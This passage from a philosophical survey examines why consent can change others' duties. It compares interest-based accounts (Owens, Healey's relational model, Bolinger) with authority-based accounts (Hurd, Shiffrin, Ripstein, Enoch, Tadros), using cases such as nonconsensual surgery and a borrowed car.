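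Owens could insist that such couples do consent, since an act can express the intention to permit even if nobody consciously thinks about it. Healey anticipates this and replies that the intention itself is often missing. Owens would do better to weaken his definition, so that openly showing willingness counts as consent unless the person makes clear that it should not. Healey objects that this would collapse the distinction between consent and choice. But a private choice would still not be consent, and neither would the host's remark to Kate, because he tells her that he is not inviting her. The main drawback is that a person could then consent without aiming to change anyone's duties. Raz's definition allowed this, but it makes consent a less clear example of a normative power.

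### Is the permissive interest more than a name?

Healey's main complaint in the 2017 article is that Owens's appeal to a permissive interest only restates what it should explain. We can explain why it is wrong to set a man on fire by pointing to the excruciating pain. Healey imagines Sally, who claims that someone on another continent would wrong a man by singing a nursery rhyme. Asked why, she says that he has an interest in the other person's not singing. Her answer has the form of an explanation, but nobody can see how the song would make his life worse. Healey thinks Owens's appeal is no better, unless there is independent reason to believe that social recognition of harmless wrongs improves our lives.

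Owens had answered a similar complaint in a 2015 reply to his critics, which Healey quotes in the thesis. He doubted that anyone could prove directly that people have a serious interest in obligation, and asked how one would prove this of knowledge or pleasure. He argued that normative interests make the best sense of our social practices and of what we value, and would explain promising, forgiveness and friendship as well as consent. That is a fair way to argue for a basic interest, and Healey agrees that direct proof may be too much to ask.

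But Owens has to do more than posit an interest wherever consent already seems to matter. Healey imagines a society that considers it seriously wrong to look at a certain constellation without your permission. If some stargazers secretly look at it, you have no reason to mind, and the society would do well to change its norms. Owens would say you have no permissive interest in the constellation. He then has to explain why you have such an interest in your bed, without repeating that people need your permission to sleep in it.

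Owens's most promising answer is that permissive interests are "embedded" in more ordinary ones, so that people could not have either without the other. We care what happens to our bodies because it may hurt, please or humiliate us, and perhaps we couldn't care about our bodies as we do without also caring whether others wrong us by touching them. Nothing similar is true of the constellation. Bennett thinks embedding gives some grounds for resisting the suspicion that normative interests are circular or redundant, because a new practice might then create interests that people did not have before. Healey replies that embedding is possible but Owens gives no positive reason to think it occurs.

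Hospitality may supply one. The publisher's description of Owens's later book *Bound by Convention* (2022) includes hospitality among the practices that give acts their significance, and connects this with the idea that being bound by a convention can be valuable for its own sake. Suppose everyone were free to sleep in any spare bed they found. Travellers would have as many beds as before, but nobody could welcome a friend by offering one. The offer means something because the friend would otherwise have no right to be there. So people seem to gain from the wrongness of uninvited visits, and not only because it keeps strangers out. This is much less plausible for surgery. Patients want surgeons to need their permission because they want control over their bodies, and few would see any other value in the requirement.

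Taylor (2013), reviewing *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, offers a way to explain bare wrongings without normative interests. People can follow a social practice only if they can see whether others are following it, and only if its rules apply to situations that recur often enough for them to learn what to do. The rules therefore cannot adjust to every unusual or hidden circumstance, so obeying them will sometimes serve nobody's interests. Taylor develops Owens's example of a father who has lost interest in his adult children. Even if they don't care whether he calls, he has a duty to keep in touch, because the practice of parenthood requires it.

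The same reasoning fits the intruder. A rule against entering homes without permission protects people from theft and fear, and an exception for careful visitors would be hopeless to apply. Owens might reply that this explains why people condemn the intruder but doesn't show that he wrongs you. Bennett similarly suspects that explaining bare wrongings by the harm such acts usually do is more psychological than moral. But Owens also relies on a convention, so his explanation is better than Taylor's only if the permissive interest adds something to the authority of the rule, which is the point in dispute.

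### Wrongs that depend on convention

Owens holds that permissive interests produce wrongs only where people recognise them. He therefore accepts that rape, apart from the harm it causes, is a wrong only against a background of social convention. Healey finds this incredible, as he does the same claim about experiments on people without their consent. He denies that the basic wrong depends on conventions, though they may help settle what counts as agreeing to sex.

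Owens has a partial answer, because he also recognises wrongs that consist in damage to ordinary interests and exist whatever people believe. A rapist who hurts and terrifies a victim therefore commits a serious wrong even in a society that does not recognise it as wrong. Owens can also condemn forcing sex on someone who has chosen not to have it, since he thinks a person's choice affects these ordinary wrongs.

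The answer doesn't cover the harmless cases. Suppose doctors in some society routinely take swabs from sleeping patients, and nobody there thinks this requires permission. If the swab damages no ordinary interest, as Owens needs to say when he uses such cases against the injury hypothesis, then his theory implies that it doesn't wrong the patient. Yet people who think the swab wrongs a sleeping patient here would probably say the same of the patient there. Owens's conclusion is easier to accept about the party, because being a guest plainly depends on social practices, but the swab is the more important case.

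### One operation, two wrongs

Healey also objects that Owens doubles the number of wrongs. A surgeon who operates without consent normally damages the patient's ordinary interests, including those in health and control. On Owens's view, the surgeon then commits one wrong by doing this damage and another by operating without the patient's permission. Owens regards the second as primary wherever a harmless version of the act is conceivable. Healey thinks this gets the order of importance wrong, since we object to such operations mainly because of the damage to patients. Owens replies that the rare harmless cases are the right ones to analyze, because in them the primary wrong occurs without anything to aggravate it.

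One act can wrong someone in two ways. A thief who steals a patient's medicine takes the patient's property and also endangers the patient. The harder case is a patient who gives free and informed consent to an operation but does not choose it. The patient might sign the form to please a relative while privately hoping that the surgeon will cancel. Afterwards the patient accepts that the surgeon had permission, but complains that the operation went against their choice. Healey thinks the surgeon has done nothing wrong. Owens seems to have to agree with the patient, because he thinks consent removes only the bare wronging.

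Owens could say that the surgeon reasonably took the consent as a sign of choice and so deserves no blame. But this only excuses the surgeon, whereas Healey judges that the surgeon did not wrong the patient at all. Owens could better reply that damaging someone's interest does not always wrong them. A patient who could have refused but said yes may have to bear the consequences. This reply gives the right verdict, but it also means that consent helps to settle whether the damage wrongs the patient. Owens had given that role to choice, so his sharp division between consent and choice would no longer hold.

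### Having the power and using it

Parmigiani grants that a permissive interest might explain why people want the power to consent, but denies that it explains why they use it. Wanting to be able to make cakes may explain why someone learns to bake, but not why they bake a cake on a particular Sunday. Similarly, once a host has the power to permit visits, his interest in having it is satisfied whether or not he invites Kate. To understand why he invites her, we have to know his personal reasons. A creditor, for example, might cancel a friend's debt because resentment over the money would spoil the friendship. Parmigiani thinks consent matters to the person who gives it because it lets them act on such reasons.

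Owens can accept most of this. Raz had already separated what justifies having a power from what justifies using it, and a theory of why people have the power need not explain why anyone lends a car. Parmigiani considers a similar reply, that permissive interests explain only why other people must respect what someone has declared, whatever the person's motives. He changes the party example to show that motives can matter even then. The host now refuses to let Kate come because he believes his partner would be upset, but Kate and the partner both know that the partner would not mind. Parmigiani thinks Kate may come without wronging the host, because their friendship entitles her to go by what he cares about rather than what he says.

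This may be true of close friends who are used to taking such liberties, but then the friendship arguably gives Kate a standing permission. Without that permission, her better information about the partner is a reason to tell the host that he is mistaken and ask again. If she could act on it without asking, the decision about who enters his home would pass to whoever understood his reasons best. Parmigiani himself accepts that, between strangers, respecting consent usually means going by what the person has said.

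### Giving up the injury hypothesis

Owens introduced normative interests partly to explain how there can be wrongs that damage no interest. Healey argues that an interest-based theory can explain this with ordinary interests if it gives up the injury hypothesis, the claim that every wrongful act has a bad effect on the victim's interests. Owens rejects that hypothesis too. Interests might instead justify a general principle, and an act might wrong someone by violating the principle, whatever its effects in the particular case. Ripstein drew a more radical lesson from the case of the intruder, replacing the appeal to harm with a principle of sovereignty.

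Healey illustrates this with Scanlon's contractualism. You could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to use your bed whenever they wished, because of your interests in privacy and autonomy. You are therefore entitled to expect people to stay out of it. The intruder who naps there wrongs you by violating that expectation, even though he leaves your privacy and autonomy no worse off in any way you could notice. This explanation doesn't require you to have an interest in the nap's being wrong. It also makes ordinary interests central again in the common cases, such as when a surgeon seriously damages those interests by ignoring a patient's refusal.

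It is less clear that the explanation avoids Murphy's complaint about contractualism, since someone who rejects a principle may be relying on what would happen if everyone followed it. Healey also doesn't explain, in the short argument about the bed, why permission should take the form of a declaration. One could add that people would also reject a principle that kept invited guests out, and that guests need some outward sign of when they are welcome. But a sign of what the host wants might be enough for that, as it is on the football pitch. Healey's own theory of consent, in the thesis, goes further by appealing to people's interest in recognising one another's control over their lives.

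## Autonomy and relationships: two other interests the power may serve

Most philosophers who explain the power to consent by an interest it serves appeal to autonomy, roughly running one's own life, rather than to Owens's interest in being wronged unless we say otherwise. Someone who can let a surgeon operate or a friend take the car, and can also refuse, has a good deal of control over their body and belongings.

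Healey remarks in his thesis that most writers take the link between autonomy and consent for granted and say little about how one leads to the other. Part of the trouble is that explanations based on autonomy start from different interests. On one version, people do best when others go by their word, because each person usually knows what is good for him or her. On another, people's choices change what is good for them, and they report those choices by consenting. A third version treats control as valuable in itself, whatever people do with it, and consent as a tool for exercising it.

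### Consent as a guide to well-being

The well-being version is close to Mill's view that people are the best judges of their own interests. On this version, a patient's "yes" is evidence that the operation will do the patient good, so a "yes" that is plainly misleading should have no force. Healey borrows an example from the philosopher Victor Tadros. A man can save a child from a burning building only if a bystander pushes him inside on a shopping trolley, past a revolving saw that will cut off his arm. He asks the bystander to push him. Even if losing the arm leaves him worse off on balance, the bystander does not wrong him by pushing.

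Sometimes another person has better evidence than you do about what would benefit you. Suppose you are ill and don't know why, and a friend with a syringe to hand learns from a doctor over the phone that an injection will cure you. The friend now has excellent grounds for thinking that you would benefit, and your opinion adds almost nothing to them. The friend still has to ask you before giving the injection.

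A defender can reply that people may fare better over the years if everyone follows a rule requiring consent, partly because people learn from their own mistakes. Healey answers that this is an empirical guess, and that patients might do better if doctors needed no permission for some treatments. Even if this were true, few people would conclude that doctors could go ahead without permission. The rule also gives a doctor no reason to obey it when breaking it would clearly help the patient. One could accept this and call consent a useful rule of thumb. Healey grants that this position is coherent, but anyone who takes it denies that a "yes" changes what the surgeon may do, instead of explaining how it does.

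### Consent as the report of a choice

The choice version offers an answer to Owens's puzzle about words and interests. On this version, a person's choice changes their interests, and they use words only to report that choice. Playing the piano every evening, for instance, isn't good for everyone, but it may become good for someone who has chosen to make it part of their life.

Healey tests this with a patient who has privately decided to have an operation and a surgeon who performs it without asking. If the patient's choice is what ends the surgeon's duty not to operate, that duty had already ended when the surgeon began. Yet the surgeon seriously wrongs the patient, so matching someone's choice is not enough to avoid wronging them.

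It isn't enough to require that the surgeon know about the patient's choice, because patients can make their choices known without giving permission. If a surgeon overhears a patient tell a visitor, "I've made up my mind to have it done," the surgeon knows about the choice but should still ask. Perhaps surgeons need a particularly clear signal when so much is at stake, and consent matters because it is the best evidence of a choice. Healey objects that consent has force even when it isn't evidence of a choice. In his example, Cassie refuses life-saving surgery because of her religion but secretly hopes that the doctors will overrule her. If they do, they will have wronged her, even though she will be relieved.

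These cases are not equally strong. Philosophers who think consent is a state of mind may resist the verdict on the surgeon, though even they can distinguish deciding to have an operation from deciding to permit it. A defender of the choice version could say that Cassie's real choice is to obey her religion and that her hope of rescue is only a wish. Owens's polite host is harder to redescribe, since nobody would say he has chosen his guests' company.

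### Consent as a tool of control

On the control version, it doesn't matter whether the outcome matches anyone's wishes. This explains what was wrong with the matching surgeon, whose patient got the operation but had no control over whether it took place. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines people who have complete rights over their bodies and homes but no power to permit anyone else to touch or enter them. She calls this conception of autonomy "so impoverished as to be utterly implausible", since people who could not permissibly touch or share a room could hardly have relationships.

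It also explains permission that goes against the speaker's wishes. In another of Tadros's examples, a student asks to borrow a car in order to skip a class. The owner would rather the student came to class, but lends the car because the decision ought to be the student's. The interest in control also extends beyond autonomy in any grand sense. Healey cites Andrei Marmor's argument that people need some control over how they present themselves in order to be a friend to one person and a colleague to another, and Andrea Sangiovanni's argument that torture and rape attack a victim's sense of self by taking such control away.

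Healey thinks this is the best of the autonomy explanations but finds gaps in it. It shows that people need some way to lift the barriers around them, but, as Owens pointed out, a private choice might be enough. It also doesn't explain why the power covers only duties owed to the person who consents. Suppose a university forbids its lecturers to have affairs with students, and a lecturer and a student fall in love. The rule restricts the student's life as much as many of the duties the lecturer owes the student, but the student can't waive it. People should surely have control only over what is theirs, as a defender will say, but this reply relies on a prior view about who is in charge of what, which the value of control does not supply.

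### Mary's barrier

Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls the control explanations the Gate Opener Model, in which consent works like the switch on a gate. On this model, the main function of consent is to give people control over whether others can enter their "legitimate domain", the areas of life in which they should be able to include or exclude others at will.

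This control might be causal or normative. A car owner has causal control if nobody will take the car without the owner's agreement, and normative control if that agreement settles whether taking the car would wrong the owner. Writers on autonomy often don't specify which they mean. Healey argues that something is missing even when a person has both.

His example recalls the time when many people believed that a husband did not need his wife's consent to sex. Mary's husband, Ted, believes this. But Mary can, by an act of will, put up a barrier that Ted cannot cross, and take it down when she wants to have sex with him. She therefore has as much causal control over what happens as a woman whose husband would never touch her against her will. Yet something is badly wrong with a marriage in which she needs the barrier, and a lack of causal control cannot explain what it is.

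Giving Mary normative control as well, so that she can settle by consenting or not whether Ted would wrong her, does not help. She would still have this power if Ted ignored it and stopped only at the barrier. Healey thinks the same would be true in a more realistic case, where people had to use weapons and elaborate security systems to manage their dealings with friends and lovers.

Suppose Carla wants to borrow a book that Dan's mother gave him. Dan could lock it away, and we can even suppose that he could, by a silent act of will, release Carla from her duty not to take it. It would still matter to their friendship that she ask him.

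### The Relational Model

What Mary and Ted lack, in Healey's view, is a shared understanding that Ted treats her consent as a limit on what he may do. On his Relational Model, a central function of consent is to make such an understanding possible. In the case of sex, it has three parts:

1. Ted is in fact guided by Mary's consent when he decides what to do, and she is guided by his.
2. Each of them believes that both are guided in this way.
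3. Each believes that the other believes it too.

The beliefs matter because people care about one another's reasons as well as one another's acts. The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that we resent someone who treads on our hand on purpose more than someone who does it by accident, though it may hurt just as much. Healey adds that two friends who always treat each other well but constantly suspect each other's motives do not have a flourishing friendship. He uses the term "relational interests" for our interests in how other people take our more ordinary interests into account. Control still matters in the theory, because the interest Ted ought to take into account is Mary's interest in deciding whether she has sex.

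The thesis uses this idea to explain why permission should take the form of a declaration. People cannot see into one another's minds, and they seldom know enough about one another's interests to judge whether someone has weighed them fairly. They need fixed points that both parties can see. Healey thinks rights provide some of these and consent provides another. If Carla takes the book only after Dan says yes, he can tell that she respects his say over it, and she knows that he can tell. Neither could be confident of this if Dan's private choice settled the matter.

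This also gives Healey an answer to Owens's puzzle. Dan's "yes" does not change his interest in controlling the book, but Carla's duty was based on a general rule by which people can show regard for such interests, rather than directly on the interest itself. A rule with that purpose has to allow people to give permission.

The model also explains why the careful intruder who naps in your bed wrongs you. He has not let your consent guide him, so he fails to treat you as someone with a say over your home, even if you never find out. This explanation doesn't require you to have an interest in the nap's being a wrong.

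A defender of the Gate Opener Model can agree that Ted is disrespectful but deny that this helps explain why consent has force. If Mary takes down the barrier because she wants to have sex with Ted, she can complain about his attitude, but perhaps not that she didn't consent to the sex. Healey replies that Ted can stop being disrespectful only by letting her consent guide him. If so, he argues, Mary's interest in not being disrespected must help justify the rules about consent.

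Ted seems disrespectful because Mary has a say that he ignores. If so, avoiding disrespect can't explain why she has a say. Similarly, the only way to respect someone's ownership of a bicycle is not to steal it, but it doesn't follow that people own bicycles in order to avoid disrespect. Healey could answer that Ted ignores Mary's interest in control, which exists before any power does. This avoids the circularity, and it fits Healey's remark that such interests already give people sufficient reason to recognise one another's authority. But then the interest in control explains why Mary has the power, and the relational interest mainly explains why she uses it through an act that Ted can see.

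Murphy's objection to Raz also applies here. A marriage may go much better if both partners recognise a power to consent, but that benefit does not show that anyone has the power.

### Strangers and one-off dealings

Mary and Ted are married, and Carla and Dan are friends. Healey claims only that relational interests help support the power in some settings, above all friendships and sexual relationships. He allows that his model may suit arm's-length economic dealings less well, but he thinks it can apply to strangers. A patient who has just met a surgeon wants control over whether the operation goes ahead, and also wants the surgeon to be guided by the thought that the patient should have that control.

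In a starker case from the thesis, a traveller does business in a country whose inhabitants believe that foreigners have no moral standing and respect the traveller's rights only for financial reasons. The traveller comes to no harm and signs the contract, so the trip achieves as much as it would have elsewhere. Healey thinks, plausibly, that knowing their attitude would still spoil the traveller's dealings with them. Recognition between strangers is also useful, because people who trust one another to observe the same basic rules can live without fear.

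But the traveller can fly home and forget about it, whereas Mary has to live with Ted. If the importance of consent depended on the value of the relationship, consent should matter much less between strangers, yet people are often stricter about it with strangers. Friends hug without asking, while a doctor needs a new patient's explicit permission for a routine examination. Healey explains this well. Friends know each other well enough to show respect in subtle ways and would find constant requests for permission stilted, while doctors and patients have less trust to draw on and need plainer signals. So the need for formal consent can grow as the relationship becomes more distant. This explains the formality, but it does not show that the wrong of touching a stranger without consent is mainly a failure of relationship.

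One-off transactions are harder to explain on the model. A householder with a burst pipe lets in a plumber, pays the bill and never sees the plumber again. The two may share a moment of recognition, but it would be odd if such moments were the reason people have the power to let plumbers in. The householder wants the pipe mended and wants to decide who comes into the house.

Consent also protects the people who receive it, as the philosopher Renée Bolinger points out in a 2019 argument that Healey discusses. She imagines a world in which surgery wrongs a patient unless the patient has a stable and autonomous desire for it. Arnold asks Beth to operate. Beth can't see his desires, and he may be mistaken about them or lying in the hope of compensation. A conscientious surgeon might well refuse, and Arnold would go without an operation that would have improved his life. If certain recognised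 words are enough to release Beth, Arnold takes over the risk and she can go ahead.

This explanation applies to both plumbers and surgeons. Healey finds it broadly convincing but notes that it doesn't explain why Arnold must be the one to consent. A law that let a third person, Cathy, authorise operations on him would reassure Beth just as well. He therefore suggests that several interests support the power, and that their relative importance varies with the setting. This is a sensible view of why consent is valuable, but it leaves open what explains the power itself. An owner who lends a car to a friend and an owner who hires one out to a stranger release the driver from the same kind of duty in the same way. If part of the explanation is common to both cases, it is more likely to be the owner's interest in control than the relationship with the driver.

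In *The Value of Uptake*, Räty (2024) argues that consent can change what a relationship is, even in a fleeting encounter. This differs from the relational function Healey identifies. When Robbie gives Fernanda, whom he has been dating for a few months, a key to his flat and tells her to come and go as she pleases, he offers her a more serious relationship. Offering a stranger on a plane part of a snack may similarly open the way to conversation. Because people have a strong interest in having a say in their relationships, Räty concludes that consent that would change a relationship takes effect only if the addressee accepts it.

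This gives the person consenting less control than the Gate Opener Model does. Räty accepts this, arguing that permissions can matter a great deal to those who receive them. But a permission, unlike a duty, leaves its recipient free to ignore it. Fernanda probably minds the offer itself, which she has already received by the time she can turn it down. If she hands back the key and stays away, her relationship with Robbie seems the same whether or not she would have wronged him by going in.

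### The surgeon who fears prison

Suppose a surgeon thinks that asking patients for permission is a waste of time, and does it only to stay out of prison. A patient who knows this, and who has no other surgeon to turn to, signs the form. The patient's control is secure, because the surgeon will certainly stop at a "no". But the surgeon treats the patient's answer much as Ted treats the barrier, so surgeon and patient don't have the kind of shared understanding that Healey values. The surgeon still has permission. The patient may resent the surgeon's attitude but can't complain of being operated on without consent.

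The defender's best reply is that relational interests explain why people have the power, but need not be satisfied each time someone uses it. Healey already holds that an act of consent can give permission even when the two people fail to reach a shared understanding, so long as both could observe the act. On this view, the patient's signature gave the surgeon a chance to show respect, which the surgeon did not take. It would be perverse to penalize the patient for the surgeon's failure by voiding the signature, since the patient could not then have the operation without being wronged.

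That seems right, but the patient knew from the start that this surgeon would never show respect, and still had the power to permit the operation. The defender has to say that people hold the power against everyone because a general rule giving them that power usually makes recognition possible. Healey had criticised the well-being version for relying on a general rule in cases where following it brings no benefit. He can reply that a surgeon who breaks the rule shows disrespect, which is bad according to his own theory. This explains why the surgeon must not operate after a "no", but it does less to explain why the surgeon may operate after a "yes" when neither person gains any recognition. The patient's interest in control explains both, whatever the surgeon's motives.

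## Authority: the power belongs to whoever is in charge of a domain

Authority-based explanations of consent hold that each person is in charge of a domain, usually their body, their property and the conduct of their own life, and that being in charge of something includes deciding what others may do with it. The owner's "yes" releases the traveller because the car is the owner's to lend, whether or not the owner benefits from lending it or from being able to lend it. People have no such power over things outside their domain, even though they would often benefit from having it. A homeowner might gain a great deal from being able to let builders onto the neighbour's land, but lacks that power because the land belongs to the neighbour.

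An authority-based view reverses the order of explanation in Healey's Gate Opener Model, which starts from the value of control. On this view, people's domains already belong to them, and the value of controlling those domains is at most a reason to be glad that they do.

### Hurd: changing duties is part of being autonomous

Heidi Hurd defends a bold version of this view in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996). She observes that a nod can turn a trespass into a dinner party or a theft into a gift, and she traces this effect to autonomy, which she understands as the capacity to make moral laws for oneself. To be able to create and remove rights and duties, she writes, "is what it means to be an autonomous moral agent". On this view, anyone who respects a patient as autonomous already accepts that the patient's consent can change what the surgeon may do. Alexander, in *The Moral Magic of Consent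 (II)*, accepts this part of her argument and agrees that a person who cannot alter others' obligations by consenting is not fully autonomous.

Hurd thinks that consent can even give someone a right to do wrong, which she calls a "stained permission". Her example is a woman who has repeated abortions because she prefers them to contraception. Hurd argues that firm supporters of abortion rights can criticise this preference and still hold that the woman's consent makes it permissible for her doctor to perform the abortions. She concludes that the doctor does not act unjustifiably, since doing what one has a right to do cannot be wrong all things considered. The case of the car that the owner's family badly needs has shown that this goes too far as a general claim. In a later chapter, *The Normative Force of Consent*, Hurd says more carefully that, on accounts like hers, consent may not be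 enough to make an act moral, but it removes any claim that the act wrongs the person who consented.

Because the power comes with autonomy, Hurd thinks people lack it only when they are not autonomous enough. She draws the conditions for this from criminal law, so consent fails under the same conditions that would excuse a defendant from blame: youth, insanity, involuntary intoxication, extreme provocation, and duress that does not have a natural cause. Since duress from natural causes does not count, a cancer patient's consent to surgery is binding even though the alternative is death.

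Hurd's treatment of youth is harder to accept. Most people would blame a fourteen-year-old for scratching a neighbour's car, but few would think the same child could consent to a tattoo across the face. She could answer that a person must be capable of a meaningful choice about the particular act, and that children understand damage to a car better than they understand a permanent tattoo. But then a person's authority depends on how well they understand what is at stake for them, which begins to look like a concern for their interests.

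### Shiffrin: no autonomous life without the power

Shiffrin (2008), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, does not find it mysterious that people can change duties by declaring that they do. Her isolated people, who cannot let anyone touch them or enter their homes, belong to an argument that the right of autonomy must include the power to consent:

1. An autonomous life requires meaningful relationships and a varied set of options.
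2. Human beings have bodies, so to have such relationships they must be able to share rooms and belongings and to touch one another.
3. If they could not waive their rights over their bodies and homes, they could not do these things without wronging one another.
4. A plausible right of autonomy cannot rule out an autonomous life, so it must include a power to waive these rights.

In Shiffrin's words, "if autonomous moral agency is possible, this power must be possible".

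Chang's main topic is promising, and she gives a longer argument of the same kind about it. She wonders whether friends and lovers need promises, or could manage with trust and shared arrangements. She recalls the philosopher James Griffin saying that he had not made a promise since he was twelve and made arrangements with people instead. Chang briefly extends the doubt to consent, where it is less convincing. Two friends who arrange to share a tent have let each other into it. If neither could release the other from the duty to keep out, they would be arranging to wrong each other.

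The third step is easier to question. A morality without consent could avoid the problem by not forbidding welcome contact. Friends could then hug without wronging each other or using a power. Shiffrin's best answer is that people need to choose particular others as friends and lovers, and that they do so partly by permitting them to do things that others may not.

The fourth step is open to Murphy's complaint against Raz, since Shiffrin seems to infer that the power exists from how badly people would live without it. Her partial answer appeals to a modest version of the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. If morality requires people to treat one another as equals in their relationships, they must have the powers they need to comply. This is better than wishful thinking, but it works only if people really could not meet the requirement without the power. Shiffrin leaves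 open whether the power to form such relationships is inherent in autonomy or only so important that people must create it for one another. She also relies heavily on what makes for a decent life, so her argument belongs partly to the interest family.

### Ripstein: sovereignty instead of harm

Mill held that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others (the harm principle), and that each individual is sovereign over their own body and mind. Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, argues that anyone who takes this sovereignty seriously must give up the harm principle. If "harm" is defined narrowly, the principle does not cover a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals want to prohibit, such as a careful intruder napping in someone else's bed. Ripstein replaces the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", which limits the state's power by appeal to people's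 independence from one another.

Ripstein develops the idea of independence in *Force and Freedom* (2009), a book on Kant's political philosophy. Valentini explains in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* that, on this view, a person is independent when nobody uses their means for ends they have not consented to. People can therefore be harmed without being wronged. A shopkeeper who opens next door to a rival and charges less may ruin the rival, but the rival is still his own master. Someone can also be wronged without suffering much harm, as when a slave with a generous master has a comfortable life but needs the master's permission for everything he does.

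This makes the effect of consent easy to understand. If the intruder wrongs you by using your bed for a purpose you have not agreed to, your agreement removes the wrong because the lack of agreement was part of it. This explanation does not require your agreement to benefit you. Even if you invited a cousin who snores and whom you dislike, his stay would not make you subject to his will.

Valentini objects that the theory is circular. We can't tell whether someone is using your means unless we know which means are yours. If your means are whatever you happen to control, then police who stop a thief violate his independence. If they are the things you have a right to, then the right to independence is only a right to use what you have a right to, and it cannot be the source of all other rights, as Ripstein intends it to be. The example of the shops depends on the same kind of assumption. The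 newcomer does the rival no wrong only if free markets entitle people to what they win in them, and John Rawls thought that this required regulation to prevent excessive inequality. Valentini suggests that Ripstein should speak of a right to a certain amount of freedom and use separate principles to decide how much each person should have.

The circularity is a bigger problem for cars than for bodies. Who owns a car depends on sales, inheritance and law, so a theory of property has to come first. We can tell whose back has the splinter in it without such a theory. That person feels the splinter and moves the back, but we need a further argument to show that they also have the final say over who may cut it.

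### Enoch: two concerns called autonomy

Writers on autonomy may not all mean the same thing by it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, distinguishes two concerns by asking when it matters that someone would have consented but did not. An unconscious patient arrives in an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors usually need consent, and this patient cannot give it. It is natural to say that the doctor may go ahead because the patient would have agreed.

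There are two reasons to doubt that this hypothetical consent achieves anything. First, a power has no effect until someone uses it. An owner who would have lent the car if anyone had asked has not lent it. Second, the patient would have agreed for some reason, such as wanting to live, and that reason seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch replies that the particular reason doesn't matter. The patient might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to loved ones or a desire to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor could proceed in each case. Since the cases have only the agreement in common, the fact that she would have agreed may help justify the transfusion after all.

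Enoch answers the doubt about unused powers by asking why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. He compares two patients who refuse a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to how she sees herself. The other is afraid of needles and would gladly be rid of the fear. Neither wants a transfusion, but only the Christian Scientist's refusal expresses a desire that she endorses. Enoch borrows this contrast from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wrote about people's desires about their own desires. Forcing treatment on the Christian Scientist is an attack on the self in a way that forcing it on the anxious patient is not. Enoch calls the concern to avoid such an attack "non-alienation".

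The other concern, "sovereignty", is about who has the final say. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. He appreciates her worry but insists. None of his deep commitments involves salt, so her refusal does not alienate him from anything. She still offends against his autonomy, because he should decide how much salt he eats.

| Patient | Is sovereignty at stake? | Is non-alienation at stake? | Enoch's view of a transfusion |
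|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would have agreed | Not in the usual way | No | Permissible |
| Unconscious, would have refused from fear of needles | Not in the usual way | No | Permissible |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Not in the usual way | Yes | Troubling; he is unsure whether it is permissible |
| Conscious, refuses from fear of needles | Yes | No | Troubling; he is unsure whether it is permissible |
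| Conscious Christian Scientist, refuses | Yes | Yes | More troubling than for the anxious patient; again he is unsure |

Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes meet the concern for non-alienation but never the concern for sovereignty. If the father has decided to have the salt, it does not matter that he would have decided otherwise in different circumstances. For the same reason, nobody can justify sex after a refusal by saying that the other person would have agreed if they had been less tired or less anxious. Enoch also thinks it hopeless to base a state's authority on what its citizens would accept if they were rational.

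If he is right, consent as a normative power belongs with sovereignty. The unconscious patient has not used a power, so something else must permit the doctor to act. Enoch takes another example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. You don't have permission to take the book, even though you know your colleague would say yes.

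Enoch does not explain why sovereignty should matter less when a patient loses consciousness. People remain in charge of their bodies while they sleep, which is why it seems wrong to swab a sleeping patient's mouth. A better explanation of why the transfusion is permissible is that the patient is still sovereign but saving her life cannot wait, whereas the doctor could ask about the swab in the morning.

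He also leaves open whether sovereignty matters in itself or only because people who make their own decisions usually live by their own commitments. If it matters only for that reason, authority is one more interest that the power serves.

### Does authority explain the power or restate it?

It seems circular to say that patients can release surgeons from the duty not to operate because patients are in charge of their own bodies. Being in charge seems to consist largely in the fact that surgeons may operate if the patient agrees and may not if the patient refuses, and this is what needed explaining. Hurd is especially open to this objection because she defines autonomy partly as the ability to change rights and duties. Autonomous people then have the power to consent by definition, but the definition doesn't show that anyone is autonomous.

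A defender can reply that being in charge involves much more than the power to consent. The owner of a car may drive it, repaint it or let it rust, and can complain if a stranger does any of these things. Ownership explains all of this as well as the power to lend the car, so it is not just another name for that power.

Being in charge of something doesn't always include being able to let others use it. A voter may vote however they like, need not give reasons and can complain of interference, but cannot let a brother cast the vote instead. A defender of this view therefore has to explain why a body is more like a car, which its owner can lend, than like a vote.

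Shiffrin grants that her isolated people's situation is imaginable, so the claim that people with sovereignty over their bodies can share them with others is substantive, not true by definition. Her argument supports this claim, but the isolated people's condition is so implausible as a form of autonomy because they would live so badly. The defender can therefore avoid repetition, but only by relying on people's interests. Someone who wants to keep authority separate from interests has to say that the explanation ends with authority.

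### Tadros: powers that are appropriate

In *Appropriate Normative Powers*, Tadros (2020) reaches a similar conclusion. He rejects accounts on which normative powers exist because they are useful, and accounts like Owens's, which are based on interests in rights and duties themselves. He thinks a power exists when it is appropriate for one person to respond to another's decision by limiting their own freedom. For example, it is appropriate for a surgeon to hold back if a patient refuses an operation, and for the surgeon's duty not to operate to end if the patient agrees.

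In an online discussion of the paper, Tadros compared this with the reason not to walk over a grave. Nobody created that reason by an act of will, and he does not think it depends on anything bad about walking there. He thinks walking there is simply inappropriate, and that other parts of morality are also like this, with no deeper value underlying them.

The account deals well with consent that serves no purpose. In one of Tadros's examples, a person agrees to let you pour custard over their head, though you have no reason to do it. If you pour it, you don't wrong them. Their consent removes a reason not to pour the custard but gives you no reason to pour it. Likewise, if an operation turns out to be useless, the patient's consent is no reason to perform it.

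But the account leaves a lot unexplained. Some people would say we keep off graves out of respect for the dead or their families, and if they are right, a further value does explain the example. The word "appropriate" also doesn't tell us whose decisions count. It is appropriate for a surgeon to hold back because the patient says so, but not for you to give up cycling because a stranger has decided you should. The obvious difference is that the body is the patient's own, while your cycling is none of the stranger's business. So Tadros seems to need the idea of authority over a domain to say when deference is appropriate.

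### Chang: can a value make reasons up to us?

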